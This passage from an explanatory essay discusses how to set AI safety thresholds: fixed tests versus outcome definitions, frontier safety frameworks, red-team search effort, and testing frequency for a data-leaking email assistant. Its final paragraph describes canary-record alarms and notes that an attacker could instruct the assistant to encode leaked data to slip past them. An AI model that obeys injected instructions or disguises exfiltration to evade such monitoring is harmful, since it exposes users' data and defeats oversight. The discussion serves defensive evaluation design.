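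The method's main advantage is that critics can see which number they disagree with. It also provides the context needed to interpret a red team's hours, since two extra weeks of evasion may deter a novice with a month to spare but hardly slow one with a year. The method works best for harm that takes weeks of preparation. A stolen email can do its damage within minutes, so the company in the earlier example can't rely on having a month to respond.

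### Fixed tests or outcome thresholds

A developer could promise not to release a model that solves more than 60% of a named set of hacking tasks. Anyone with the tasks could check the promise and compare developers. The developer couldn't raise the limit to 80% after its model scored 70%.

Such tests become outdated quickly, however. Grey and Segerie give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems released in late 2024. The mathematician Terence Tao thought the problems would stay hard for AI for several years, and the best models at the time solved under 2%. A few months later, OpenAI's o3 solved 25.2%. If all new models soon exceed a limit, the test no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones. With a fixed set of attacks, developers train their models to resist it, so the scores make models look safer each year. Evaluators can regenerate the items,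 but then they lose some of the comparability that made a fixed test attractive.

The alternative is to define the threshold by an outcome and leave the method open. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, does this. When OpenAI announced that version, it described the framework's two capability levels: High, for a model that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and Critical, for one that "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". These definitions will still make sense when today's tests are useless. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for Californian law and the EU Code in May 2026, it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

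Somebody still has to decide whether the evidence meets the definition. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 6 August, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical capability in its Astra model. OpenAI could act on its experts' doubts because the model didn't first have to reach a particular score on a fixed test. But another developer might have decided that the same results fell short of "unprecedented", and outsiders would have struggled to show that this was wrong. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't state a required level of assurance and hardly discusses the evaluations.

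A specification can reduce this discretion by stating what to decide when a test is inconclusive. "Release unless the evidence shows Critical capability" and "don't release unless the evidence rules it out" use the same threshold, but after an inconclusive test the first allows release and the second forbids it.

Anthropic's policy has combined both approaches. Grey and Segerie described it in 2025 as setting AI Safety Levels modelled on the containment levels of biology laboratories, with stricter tests and safeguards at each higher level. Models had to pass evaluations in areas such as hacking and biology before development could continue. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

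Companies can also keep a threshold and change what happens when a model crosses it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". After the April 2025 revision, it would consider releasing a high-risk model with appropriate safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. Such changes matter outside the companies too, because new laws increasingly treat these safety policies as a way to hold companies to account, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)*, which assesses twelve of the policies against 65 criteria.

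### A fixed threshold with an open search

A compromise is to fix the tolerated harm and a minimum search effort, let the testers use any method, and repeat the test on a schedule. The email specification takes this approach. The $100,000 limit stays the same from one test to the next, while the experts can use an attack invented last week.

This prevents the most obvious abuses, such as the developer raising the limit after a bad result or calling a two-hour search a pass. For the limit to hold over several years, the developer should have to publish any change, with its reasons, before the next test begins. The EU Code already requires a version number and an explanation when a company updates its framework, although it lets the company make the change.

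The minimum effort is harder to set in advance. Experts may find many more weaknesses in 200 hours in 2027 than in 2026, because they will have better tools and more published attacks to copy. Requiring the same number of hours each year therefore doesn't keep the test equally thorough. Testers can also use the hours badly. To exclude incompetent teams, an evaluator could require each team to find at least eight of ten weaknesses planted in a copy of the product.

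The testing schedule should depend on how fast losses accumulate. Suppose attackers discover a method that works on the email assistant 60% of the time, and neither the company nor its testers hear of it. With ten attempts a year and $200,000 per leak, the expected loss is $1.2 million a year, or $100,000 a month. If the company tests every six months and the discovery is equally likely to come at any time, attackers will have the method for an average of three months before the next test. That would cost $300,000, three times what the company tolerates in a year, even if the next test is certain to find the method. Testing every two months would reduce the expected loss to $100,000, which is still the company's entire allowance for the year.

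Detecting an attack may be cheaper than testing more often. The company can leave a few false customer records in real mailboxes and set an alarm for any message that contains one. If the alarm usually goes off within a week, the expected loss falls to about $25,000, and the scheduled tests can stay six months apart. But an attacker who knows about the alarm may tell the assistant to encode whatever it sends, so the testers have to try to evade the alarm as well.
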